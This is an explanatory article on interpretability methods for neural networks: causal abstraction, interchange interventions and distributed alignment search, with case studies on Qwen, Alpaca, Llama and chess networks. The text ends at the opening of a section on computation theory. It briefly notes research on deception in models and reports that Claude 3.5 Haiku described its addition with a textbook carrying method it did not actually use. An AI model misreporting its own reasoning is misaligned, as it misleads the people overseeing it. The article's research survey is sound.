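# Describing very large neural networks at the level of detail an application needs

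## What is an abstract description of a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. During training, an optimisation procedure repeatedly changes the weights slightly until the function's outputs on many examples are close to the desired ones. The large language models behind today's chatbots have billions of weights, and no engineer chose any of them individually. So there is no design document that explains how such a network adds two numbers, or why it refused a request. Interpretability research tries to produce such explanations after training. They are far shorter than the network and use terms a person can follow, such as "these twelve neurons compare the two numbers". An abstract description is an explanation of this kind. It omits most of the numerical detail and keeps what matters for some question.

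### How a transformer turns text into activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single digits, and looks up a vector (a list of a few thousand numbers) for each one. From then on, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lays out, each layer changes a token's vector only by adding something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. With some technical details left out, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

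$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each head as retrieving information from the residual streams of earlier tokens and adding it to the current token's stream. The term $f$ comes from the feed-forward layer, which works on one token at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a single number from the residual stream and uses it to scale a fixed vector, which the layer adds back to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

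Activations are the numbers that the network computes between input and output. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026) studies Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model with public weights. The model has 28 layers, a residual stream of 3,584 numbers, and 18,944 neurons in each layer. On a prompt of 36 tokens, the neurons alone produce about 19 million activations.

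### Why the weights do not answer the question

Anyone who has the weights can compute all of these activations exactly, repeat the run, and change any number partway through. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare this to being a physicist who could see and move every atom at will, and point out that such access still does not guarantee understanding.

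Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and someone asks why. It is true that a certain sequence of multiplications and additions gave "Austin" the highest score, but the same kind of answer fits every output of the model, so it does not show whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or memorised the sentence. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term "re-description fallacy" for attempts to settle such disputes by pointing to matrix multiplication or next-token prediction. They argue that even a complete mathematical description would be useless on its own as an explanation of what the network does in a specific context. Similarly, scientists have mapped every neuron and connection of the worm *C. elegans*, but He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability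 of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that the map alone was not enough to describe how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

Making the description shorter is also not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding closely to compression, but they concede that a zip file is no easier to understand than the longer original.

### Three choices that fix a description

A statement about a network is specific enough to test once its author has decided what it describes, what vocabulary it uses, and which inputs it should hold for.

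An abstract description of a neural network can cover a behaviour (which outputs follow which inputs), one activation, a component such as a neuron or an attention head, or a computation that runs through many components. It can be written in terms of weights, named components, steps of an algorithm or everyday words. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes descriptions in terms of single neurons awkward. Many researchers therefore prefer learned features, which are directions in activation space that are each meant to stand for one concept.

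The range of inputs that a description covers is easy to leave out, but without it the description can mislead. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model put most of its probability on endings above 32, and they traced this to a small set of attention heads and feed-forward layers. "These components compute greater-than" seems a fair summary for sentences of this kind. But when a sentence gave the year a war ended and the model had to predict the year it started, the model used the same components and again predicted larger numbers, which was now wrong.

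Descriptions of the same object on the same inputs can use very different vocabularies. For example, Hindupur and colleagues had Qwen complete "The maximum of $y_1$ and $y_2$ is" for pairs of two-digit numbers, and at least four descriptions of what happens are true.

The lowest level of description is the arithmetic, which consists of more than two hundred billion multiplications for one prompt. It is exact and holds for any input, but it does not identify any step as a comparison.

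One level up in abstraction, we describe the computation in terms of the network's components. At the position of the second number, head 14 of layer 14 attends to the first number and copies information about it. Twelve of the 37,888 neurons in layers 14 and 15, six in each layer, then contribute to the comparison. A single direction in the residual stream after layer 15 represents the outcome.

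The third description is an algorithm, and it would still make sense if other components carried it out. The network stores the size of each number as a distance along a direction of its own, on a curved scale close to a logarithm, and adds the two:

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

Each pair of numbers thus becomes a point on a plane. The network compares the two numbers within limited regions of that plane and combines the local comparisons into one result for the whole range. This result represents the position of the larger number in the pair, not its value. Copying activations from a run on the pair (60, 10) into a run on (3, 10) made the model output 3, because the copied activations encoded "the first one" and not "60".

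The fourth description is a sentence: the model gives the larger number when asked for the maximum of two different two-digit numbers. Hindupur and colleagues checked all 8,010 ordered pairs and found no exceptions.

Nobody could have predicted the answer 3 from that last sentence, which is also the description most likely to mislead if "two-digit" is left out. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* that several language models picked the larger of two numbers only 50–70% of the time when one was in scientific notation, as in $5.7 \times 10^2$ against 580. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that, for quantities with units of measurement, accuracy fell when the two quantities were close. It also reports that two cues, the difference between the numerals and the difference between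 the scales of the units, predicted the models' preferences better than the alternatives it tested. These results make "language models pick the larger number" a poor general description, though they do not refute the sentence about Qwen and bare two-digit numbers.

### Marr's levels

Before language models existed, David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, distinguished three levels at which a system can be described. The computational level is the function the system performs. The algorithmic level is the steps it follows and how it represents information. The implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr and colleagues illustrate the levels with a cash register. Its function is addition. It may add decimal digits from right to left, carrying as needed, and either gears or silicon can execute that procedure.

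He and colleagues ask interpretability researchers to state which of these levels their main claim is about. "This model completes sentences grammatically" is a computational claim. "The model finds the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural, and matches the verb" is an algorithmic claim, and "these neurons encode the number of the subject" is a claim about implementation. The distinction matters in practice for questions such as deception. A researcher can look for the neurons involved in lying (implementation) or ask how a model represents the truth alongside an intention to deceive (algorithm), but both projects first need an account of what counts as lying for a language model. In 2024 they judged that most work had gone into implementation and that the computational level remained underexplored. They also argue that the levels constrain each other, since knowing what a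 task requires narrows the search for algorithms, and knowing the hardware rules some algorithms out.

Marr's levels are harder to apply to neural networks than this suggests, because researchers disagree about where the implementation level begins. He and colleagues include circuits, neurons and attention heads in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi limit it to the matrix multiplications and the chips that run them, and hold that people already know essentially everything about it. The twelve comparison neurons in Qwen are therefore an implementation finding under the first definition and a higher-level finding under the second. Marr's levels also classify studies by the kind of question they answer, which doesn't determine how much detail the answers keep.

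### A part in detail or the whole in outline

A description of a network can leave out whole parts of it, or it can leave out detail throughout. The forum essay *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* compares these to a chapter of a book and a summary of it. The chapter gives part of the text word for word, while the summary covers all of the text without fixing the wording. Similarly, a full account of one part of a network can closely predict the network's outputs on a few inputs, while a coarse account of the whole can predict some properties of its outputs on many.

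The essay's example of a (partly) coarse account is a study of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether its network contained human chess concepts. They treated a concept as a rule that assigns a number to a position, for example to record whether a side has both bishops, how safe the king is, or how freely the pieces can move. Many of the rules came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and the team wrote 116 more. They fitted a probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in training. A probe is a simple separate model trained to predict the concept's value from the activations. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board. Many concepts were easier to predict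 from the internal layers than from the board, which suggests that the network computes something related to them. The team also approximated the network's estimate of who is winning by a weighted sum of concepts. Early in training, material (who has more pieces) had most of the weight, and king safety and mobility became important only late.

This describes an aspect of the whole network in words any chess player knows. It does not explain how the network uses the concepts, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Using a list of human concepts also limited what the probes could find. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later reported features in AlphaZero's games that human games lack, and extracted new concepts from the network that such a list could not have revealed. Four top grandmasters then studied these concepts.

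A correct account of one part of a network may still fail to predict what the network does. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that treats the 64 squares as tokens. They kept only puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it does not. In many of these, one attention head carries information from the square where the player will move after the opponent's reply back to the square of the immediate move. This claim is precise but narrow, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that the head plays a weaker role in other types of puzzle. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override Leela's look-ahead altogether.

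The two approaches meet when the part grows to cover the whole network and the outline becomes fine-grained. Researchers have come close to this for small networks trained on one arithmetic task, but not for large language models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that even their successful case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, captured only a small fraction of its mechanisms.

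### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the system reasoned.

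Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a harmless example of a model misdescribing its own computation. Lindsey and colleagues found that when it adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. Together they yield 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the standard textbook explanation, and the model learned to write explanations from text written by people.

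The carrying procedure also gives 95, so comparing outputs cannot expose the error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate states also match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a stated distribution of inputs. Behavioural faithfulness is enough to support a claim about behaviour, but a claim about an algorithm needs explanatory faithfulness. Activations don't come with labels such as "the carried 1", so matching them to the explanation requires a translation between the two. Causal abstraction, which Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe in *Mechanistic?* as a theory of faithful simplification, supplies the formal conditions for a match. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that researchers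 assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

### Ablation, steering and replacement

In most of these tests, researchers intervene on the network by altering an internal value during a run and observing the effect. They do this because information can be recoverable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing the block letters of a word into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but that would not mean that the pond represents the word. Yuchi, Du and Eisner found a real example, in which a simple classifier could tell from the models' activations which of two numbers was larger, even though the models often failed to give that answer.

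Ablation removes a value, often by setting it to zero. The attention head in Leela has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues zeroed only the weight that links the two squares in their account. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this cut the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

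Steering adds a chosen direction $d$ to an activation $x$ with strength $\alpha$, giving $x' = x + \alpha d$. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model normally plans to end the second line with "rabbit". When the researchers injected the concept "green" before that line began, the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green".

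Replacement, or interchange intervention, takes the value from a run on a different input. To replace only the part of an activation that a description mentions, Hindupur and colleagues compute

$$x' = x + PP^\top(x^{\text{other}} - x)$$

where the columns of $P$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span that part. Their score is the share of cases in which the model then gives the answer that the description predicts. Replacing just the plane that holds the two numbers succeeded in 81% of cases when the two inputs differed in the first number and in about 95% when they differed in the second. Holding the twelve neurons at their old values during the replacement lowered the success rate considerably, and this is the evidence that the comparison runs through them.

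An intervention can show that a component is sufficient for a behaviour or, separately, that it is necessary. Hanna and colleagues tested both, measuring the probability on correct years minus the probability on incorrect ones, which was 81.7% for the intact model. To test sufficiency, they gave the real sentence only to the pathways in their account and gave the rest of the network a sentence with a start year ending in 01. The score was 72.7%. To test necessity, they swapped the two inputs, and the score fell to −36.6%. Hindupur and colleagues claim only sufficiency for the directions they found in Qwen. A network may have other routes to the same answer, so an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the component was unused.

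## When is a simple model a true description of a large network?

Each replacement experiment on Qwen tested one prediction of one description. An algorithm implies many such predictions, because it determines what the output would have been if any intermediate step had produced a different result. Causal abstraction bases its definition on these predictions, so that a simple model is a true description of a network if it correctly predicts, after translation, what interventions do to the network.

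### Causal models and interventions

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats both the network and its description as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and functions, called mechanisms, that compute each variable from others. Running the model means setting the inputs and applying the mechanisms in order until every variable has a value. A neural network and a short program both fit this format. In the network, the variables are the activations, and the mechanisms follow from the weights.

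Their example of a simple model is a circuit with four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1. The variable $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equal and 0 if they differ, and $B_2$ does the same for $A_3$ and $A_4$. The output $C$ is 1 if $B_1 = B_2$, meaning that both pairs are equal or both are unequal. Psychologists give a version of this task, with shapes and faces, to young children and animals. Humans and chimpanzees can solve it, and some researchers have argued that neural networks could not learn a solution that generalises.

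An intervention overrides a mechanism. When $B_2$ is set to 1, $A_3$ and $A_4$ no longer affect it, but everything downstream of $B_2$ runs as usual. In an interchange intervention, the input the model is processing is called the base, and the input that supplies the new value is called the source.

### Translate then run, or run then translate

Call the network $\mathcal{L}$, for low-level, and the simple model $\mathcal{H}$, for high-level. Comparing them takes two translations. The map $\tau$ turns the values of the network's variables into values for the variables of $\mathcal{H}$, and the map $\omega$ turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on $\mathcal{H}$. Then $\mathcal{H}$ is an exact transformation of $\mathcal{L}$ if

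$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers, where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network with the intervention in place. On the left-hand side, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right-hand side, we translate the intervention first and then run the simple model. The two routes must end at the same values. Since setting the inputs is itself an intervention, the condition includes agreement on ordinary behaviour.

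This definition puts few limits on the translation. Constructive abstraction is a stricter version, in which the simple model results from ignoring distinctions in the detailed one. Each high-level variable $X$ has a group of low-level variables, $\Pi_X$, and a map, $\pi_X$, that converts the values of that group into a value of $X$. A low-level variable can belong to one group or none. The groups and maps determine $\tau$ and $\omega$. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that every translation of this kind breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one.

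### A network that can be checked by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network that implements the equality circuit. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Every neuron applies the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(n) = \max(0, n)$, which turns negative numbers into 0. The first hidden layer, $h$, takes the difference within each pair, once in each direction:

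$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \qquad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

The second hidden layer, $g$, compares the two pairs and also passes on the total for each:

$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4), \qquad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2)$$

$$g_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2), \qquad g_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4)$$

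The output is a weighted sum of these four values:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_1 + g_2 - 0.99\,g_3 - 0.99\,g_4)$$

The inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$ correspond to $A_1$ to $A_4$. $B_1$ corresponds to the first two hidden neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. $B_2$ corresponds to $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same way. $C$ is 1 if $y \le 0$, so a positive output means "not alike". The second hidden layer, $g$, has no counterpart in the circuit.

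Take the input $x = (1, 1, 0, 1)$, where the first pair is equal and the second is not. The four differences are $(0, 0, -1, 1)$, and the ReLU turns them into $h = (0, 0, 0, 1)$. The sums in the second layer are $(-1, 1, 0, 1)$, so $g = (0, 1, 0, 1)$. The output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 0.99) = 0.01$$

This is positive, so $C = 0$. The circuit matches at every step, with $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 0$, and $C = 0$ because $B_1$ and $B_2$ differ.

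For an interchange intervention, keep this input as the base and use $(1, 0, 1, 1)$ as the source. On the source, the network computes $h = (1, 0, 0, 0)$. Its first pair is unequal, so $B_1$ is 0 there. Now copy the source's values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ into the run on the base:

$$h = (1, 0, 0, 1), \qquad g = (0, 0, 1, 1), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1.98) = 0$$

The output now means "alike". The circuit predicts this too, because $C$ becomes 1 when $B_1$ is set to 0 and $B_2$ is still 0. Without the intervention, the network outputs "not alike" for both the base and the source, so the new answer depends on combining one judgement from each run and cannot have been copied from the source.

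One successful intervention doesn't establish an abstraction, but in this network it is possible to check them all at once. Let $a = h_1 + h_2$ and $b = h_3 + h_4$. On binary inputs, each sum is 0 if its pair is equal and 1 if it is unequal. The rest of the network uses only these two sums:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|a - b| - 0.99(a + b)\big)$$

| First pair | Second pair | $a$ | $b$ | Value before the last ReLU | $y$ | $C$ |
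|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| equal | unequal | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| unequal | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| unequal | unequal | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 |

Any interchange intervention on the two groups leads to one of these four rows, and the circuit gives the right $C$ in each. The negative output weights are essential because with $+0.99$ in their place, two unequal pairs would produce 1.98 and the network would wrongly classify them as "not alike".

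The match holds only for activations that some input can produce. Suppose we set $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 5, which no binary input does, and leave $h_3$ and $h_4$ at 0. By the rule above, $h_1 = h_2$ means the first pair is equal, so the circuit predicts "alike", but the network computes $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$ and outputs "not alike". This is why the definition lets the maps $\pi_X$ leave some values untranslated. It is also why the usual test is interchange interventions, which insert into each group only values that have occurred on a real input.

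A simple model can also be a false description of a system that produces the right outputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit that computes whether the first pair is equal, and separately computes its output from all four inputs. It gives the same outputs as the equality circuit, but changing its stored result for the first pair never affects the output, whereas changing $B_1$ always does.

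### Scoring partial agreement

Large networks almost never match a simple model exactly, so researchers measure how closely the two agree. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction using three choices: a measure of similarity between the network's translated result and the simple model's prediction, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the average, that combines the similarities into one score. These choices depend on the purpose. In a safety application, for example, some inputs may require a perfect match while others matter less.

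The most common score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). It is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output, once translated, equals the output of the simple model:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{b,\,s}\big[\,\tau(\mathcal{L}_{\Pi_X \leftarrow s}(b)) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

Here $b$ is the base, $s$ is the source, and the arrow means that the variables take the values they have on $s$. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy at predicting outputs.

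The equality network has an IIA of 100%. If a researcher mistakenly matches $B_1$ with $h_1$ alone, and all inputs are equally likely, the score is still 11/16, or 69%, because $h_1$ carries half of the relevant information. An intervention that changes nothing scores 50%, because the source's first pair leads to the same prediction as the base's own in half of the cases. So a description can score 69% on a yes/no task even if it gets the location of a variable wrong.

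### Distributed alignment search

The hand-built network stores $B_1$ in two separate neurons, but trained networks seldom give a variable its own neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two neurons that store the bits $x_1$ and $x_2$ along axes tilted by 20 degrees. One neuron holds $0.94x_1 + 0.34x_2$ and the other holds $-0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$. Both bits can be recovered exactly, but replacing either neuron's value disturbs both bits. To replace $x_1$ alone, one has to replace the part of the activation along its tilted axis.

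Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such axes from data. The researcher first writes down a high-level model, picks one of its variables, and picks a place in the network to look for it, usually the residual stream at one layer and one token. The search then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a base and a source, and use the high-level model to compute what the output should be if the chosen variable took its value from the source.
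2. Run the network on the base, replacing the part of the activation that lies along a set of candidate directions with the corresponding part from the source.
3. Compare the network's output with the output from step 1, and adjust the directions slightly to bring the two closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The replacement works as in the Qwen experiments, except that gradient descent now chooses the directions, which are the columns of the matrix $P$. In symbols, it minimises

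$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{L}_{P \leftarrow s}(b),\; \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving the target output a low probability. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs of inputs. Because DAS only looks for straight directions, it can miss variables that a network stores in a curved or otherwise nonlinear way. But some restriction of this sort is necessary, since the test becomes trivial if it allows arbitrary translations.

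*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method. In a network trained on an equality task, it found directions that matched the equality variable perfectly. It also found a perfect match for lexical entailment, the relation between words such as "dog" and "animal", but those directions consisted of smaller parts that encoded the identities of the words. The identities of two words determine whether one entails the other, so replacing both encoded identities changes the answer as predicted. A network can therefore get a perfect score while storing something more detailed than the variable in the description.

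### Price comparison in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with seven billion parameters, 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. They prompted it to answer "yes" if a given price lay between two limits and "no" otherwise. Prices ranged from $0.00 to $9.99, and the limits were between $2.50 and $7.50 apart. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

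Running DAS separately for every possible number of directions would have been too slow, so the team developed Boundless DAS, which learns that number along with the directions. They ran it at seven layers and on each token from the start of the price to the end of the prompt, using three random starting points, and reported the best result.

They compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. Two of them check the price against the limits. In one, the only intermediate variable is whether the price is above the lower limit. The other adds a variable for whether the price is below the upper limit. The third model computes the midpoint of the range and checks whether the price is close enough to it. The fourth passes the whole range along as a single variable and compares the price with it only in the last step.

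Suppose an intervention's base input asks whether $2.00 is between $3.00 and $8.00, and its source input asks whether $5.00 is between $1.00 and $6.00. The base answer is "no" because $2.00 is below the lower limit. If Alpaca checks the limits, replacing the base's result for "above the lower limit" with the source's should change the answer to "yes", because $2.00 is also below $8.00.

| Intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
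|---|---|---|
| Price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Price is above the lower limit, price is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The contrast between the rows is more informative than any single score. The two limit-checking models match or exceed Alpaca's own accuracy, while the other two improve on random directions by only about a tenth. The models in the top two rows can both be true, because the one-variable model is a coarser version of the two-variable model.

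A search over millions of adjustable numbers might find directions that work only on the prompts used to train it. To test for this, Wu and colleagues learned directions for the lower-limit check with the range fixed at $5.49 to $8.49, where the IIA was 0.94, and applied them unchanged to the range $2.51 to $5.51, where it was 0.95. For the two-variable model, the IIA stayed at 0.83 when they added irrelevant text before the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". They also applied the method to a network of the same design with random weights, which cannot do the task. Some directions scored up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most frequent answer, but they fell to 0% on every transfer test. These controls are better evidence than the headline score that Alpaca really performs the limit checks.

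### Calendar arithmetic in Llama

A more recent application goes further by using the directions found by DAS to decide between two algorithms and then to identify the neurons involved. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so the model might move six steps around that circle. It might instead add $6 + 8 = 14$, as it would for any other numbers, and then convert 14 into February.

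The team ran DAS on questions about months, weekdays and hours, and on plain addition. The high-level variables for months were the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. If the starting month in a question about two months after April is replaced with October from another question, the model should answer December. For all three calendar tasks, the IIA for both inputs was above 95% at the last token just before the feed-forward layer of layer 18. Right after that feed-forward layer, the score for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, while the score for the result rose to 100%. This locates the step where the model combines the two inputs, but both algorithms have such a step.

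To tell the algorithms apart, Feucht and colleagues transferred activations between tasks. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into an arbitrary question about months, the model tended to answer "February". For months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly unaided, and the success rate was at least 40% in all three calendar tasks. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers with extra hundreds, this transfer gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, and it never produced a month.

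The decisive test uses questions with the same answer but different sums. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March and are the same point on the circle, but when the model's representations of them were transferred into an addition problem, they produced different numbers. The model had therefore computed an ordinary sum at this stage, even though the variable "resulting month" had scored 100% IIA there. As with lexical entailment, a perfect IIA did not rule out a more detailed variable, and finding that variable required a new prediction. On questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transfer still recovered the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time, so the mistake often came later, when the model converted the sum to a month.

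The team also used the directions for the sum to find the neurons that write to them, including 28 in the feed-forward layer of layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. Setting these 28 to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas setting all the others in the layer to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into clusters that track the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. None has the period of 7, 12 or 24 that calendar arithmetic would suggest. The account is still incomplete, because it covers only one model and questions that count forwards, and it doesn't explain how later layers turn 14 into February.

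### What a middling score can hide

An IIA of 70% could mean that a description is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for the rest. Puyin, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these possibilities in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, and link two inputs if replacement between them has the predicted effect in both directions. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.

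In a toy example, the small language model GPT-2 was trained to evaluate the formula "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$". The first high-level model was deliberately crude, with the final answer as its only variable. At one location in the network, this variable had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. It worked mostly on inputs where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false. On those inputs the answer equals $o_3$, so the location could hold $o_3$ alone and still look as if it held the answer. Adding "$o_1$ and $o_2$" as a variable and repeating the procedure recovered the structure of the formula. It also ruled out "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)", which no test of outputs could have excluded because the two formulas are logically equivalent.

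The same procedure showed the limits of a description of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which has about two billion parameters. The prompt listed ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked about one of them. According to the description, the model stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the answer. Only 24% of input pairs were interchangeable. The description held well for the first three statements and the last, but mostly failed for the six in between.

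High scores within a group need careful interpretation, however. In another test, Puyin and colleagues looked for directions in Llama-3.1-8B that represent the language of a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was around 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Replacing the language of one English-speaking city with that of another should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect would also pass. The failures across languages are more informative, and they show that the directions do not capture language in general.

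### The high-level model has to come from a person

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses the term "what-then-where" for this approach, in which a researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches for it in the network. DAS automates only the search. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only the causal models they thought of, and that failing to find a variable does not prove it is absent. The procedure of Puyin and colleagues suggests how to repair a description, but someone must still specify the task and a first candidate. They built a high-level model from almost nothing only in the toy example, where they already knew the formula.

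A failed search is therefore hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic, on inputs chosen so that replacing the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, the replacement had this effect in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. These scores are very low, though they are not comparable to the 50% baseline of a yes/no task because success required one exact number. The model may not use a carry at all, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds through parallel pathways. It may also store the carry nonlinearly or somewhere the search did not look.

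A successful search, on the other hand, establishes only that one candidate did better than the others. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* used DAS to compare two ways of deciding whether a quantity $r_1u_1$, such as 110 cm, is larger than $r_2u_2$, such as 1.2 m. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ as the sizes of the units, one candidate converts both quantities to a common scale before comparing them, and the other compares numbers with numbers and units with units before adding the results:

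$$(\log r_1 + \log s_1) - (\log r_2 + \log s_2) > 0$$

$$(\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2) > 0$$

The two formulas are rearrangements of each other and differ only in their intermediate variables, the terms in brackets. Because they always give the same answer, choosing between them requires interventions. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the second formula had the higher IIA at every layer reported when both were given the same total number of directions. The first still scored above chance, which suggests that the model also represents the converted quantities to some extent. The study therefore presents its result as a ranking of the candidates it tested and does not rule out an explanation that nobody has proposed.

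## Can any algorithm be read into any network?

Whether a simple model passes an intervention test depends on which translations the test allows between the model's variables and the network's activations. Philosophers of computation, who used a rock as their standard example, met the same difficulty decades before anyone tried to interpret a language model.

### A rock that runs every program

On a natural account, a physical object runs a program when the object's states correspond to the program's states and follow one another in the right order. *Computation in Context* (2024) makes this "simple mapping account" precise. There must be a function $f$ from the object's states to the program's states such that, whenever the object is in a state $p_1$ with $f(p_1) = m_1$ and the program goes from $m_1$ to $m_2$, the object goes into a state $p_2$ with $f(p_2) = m_2$.

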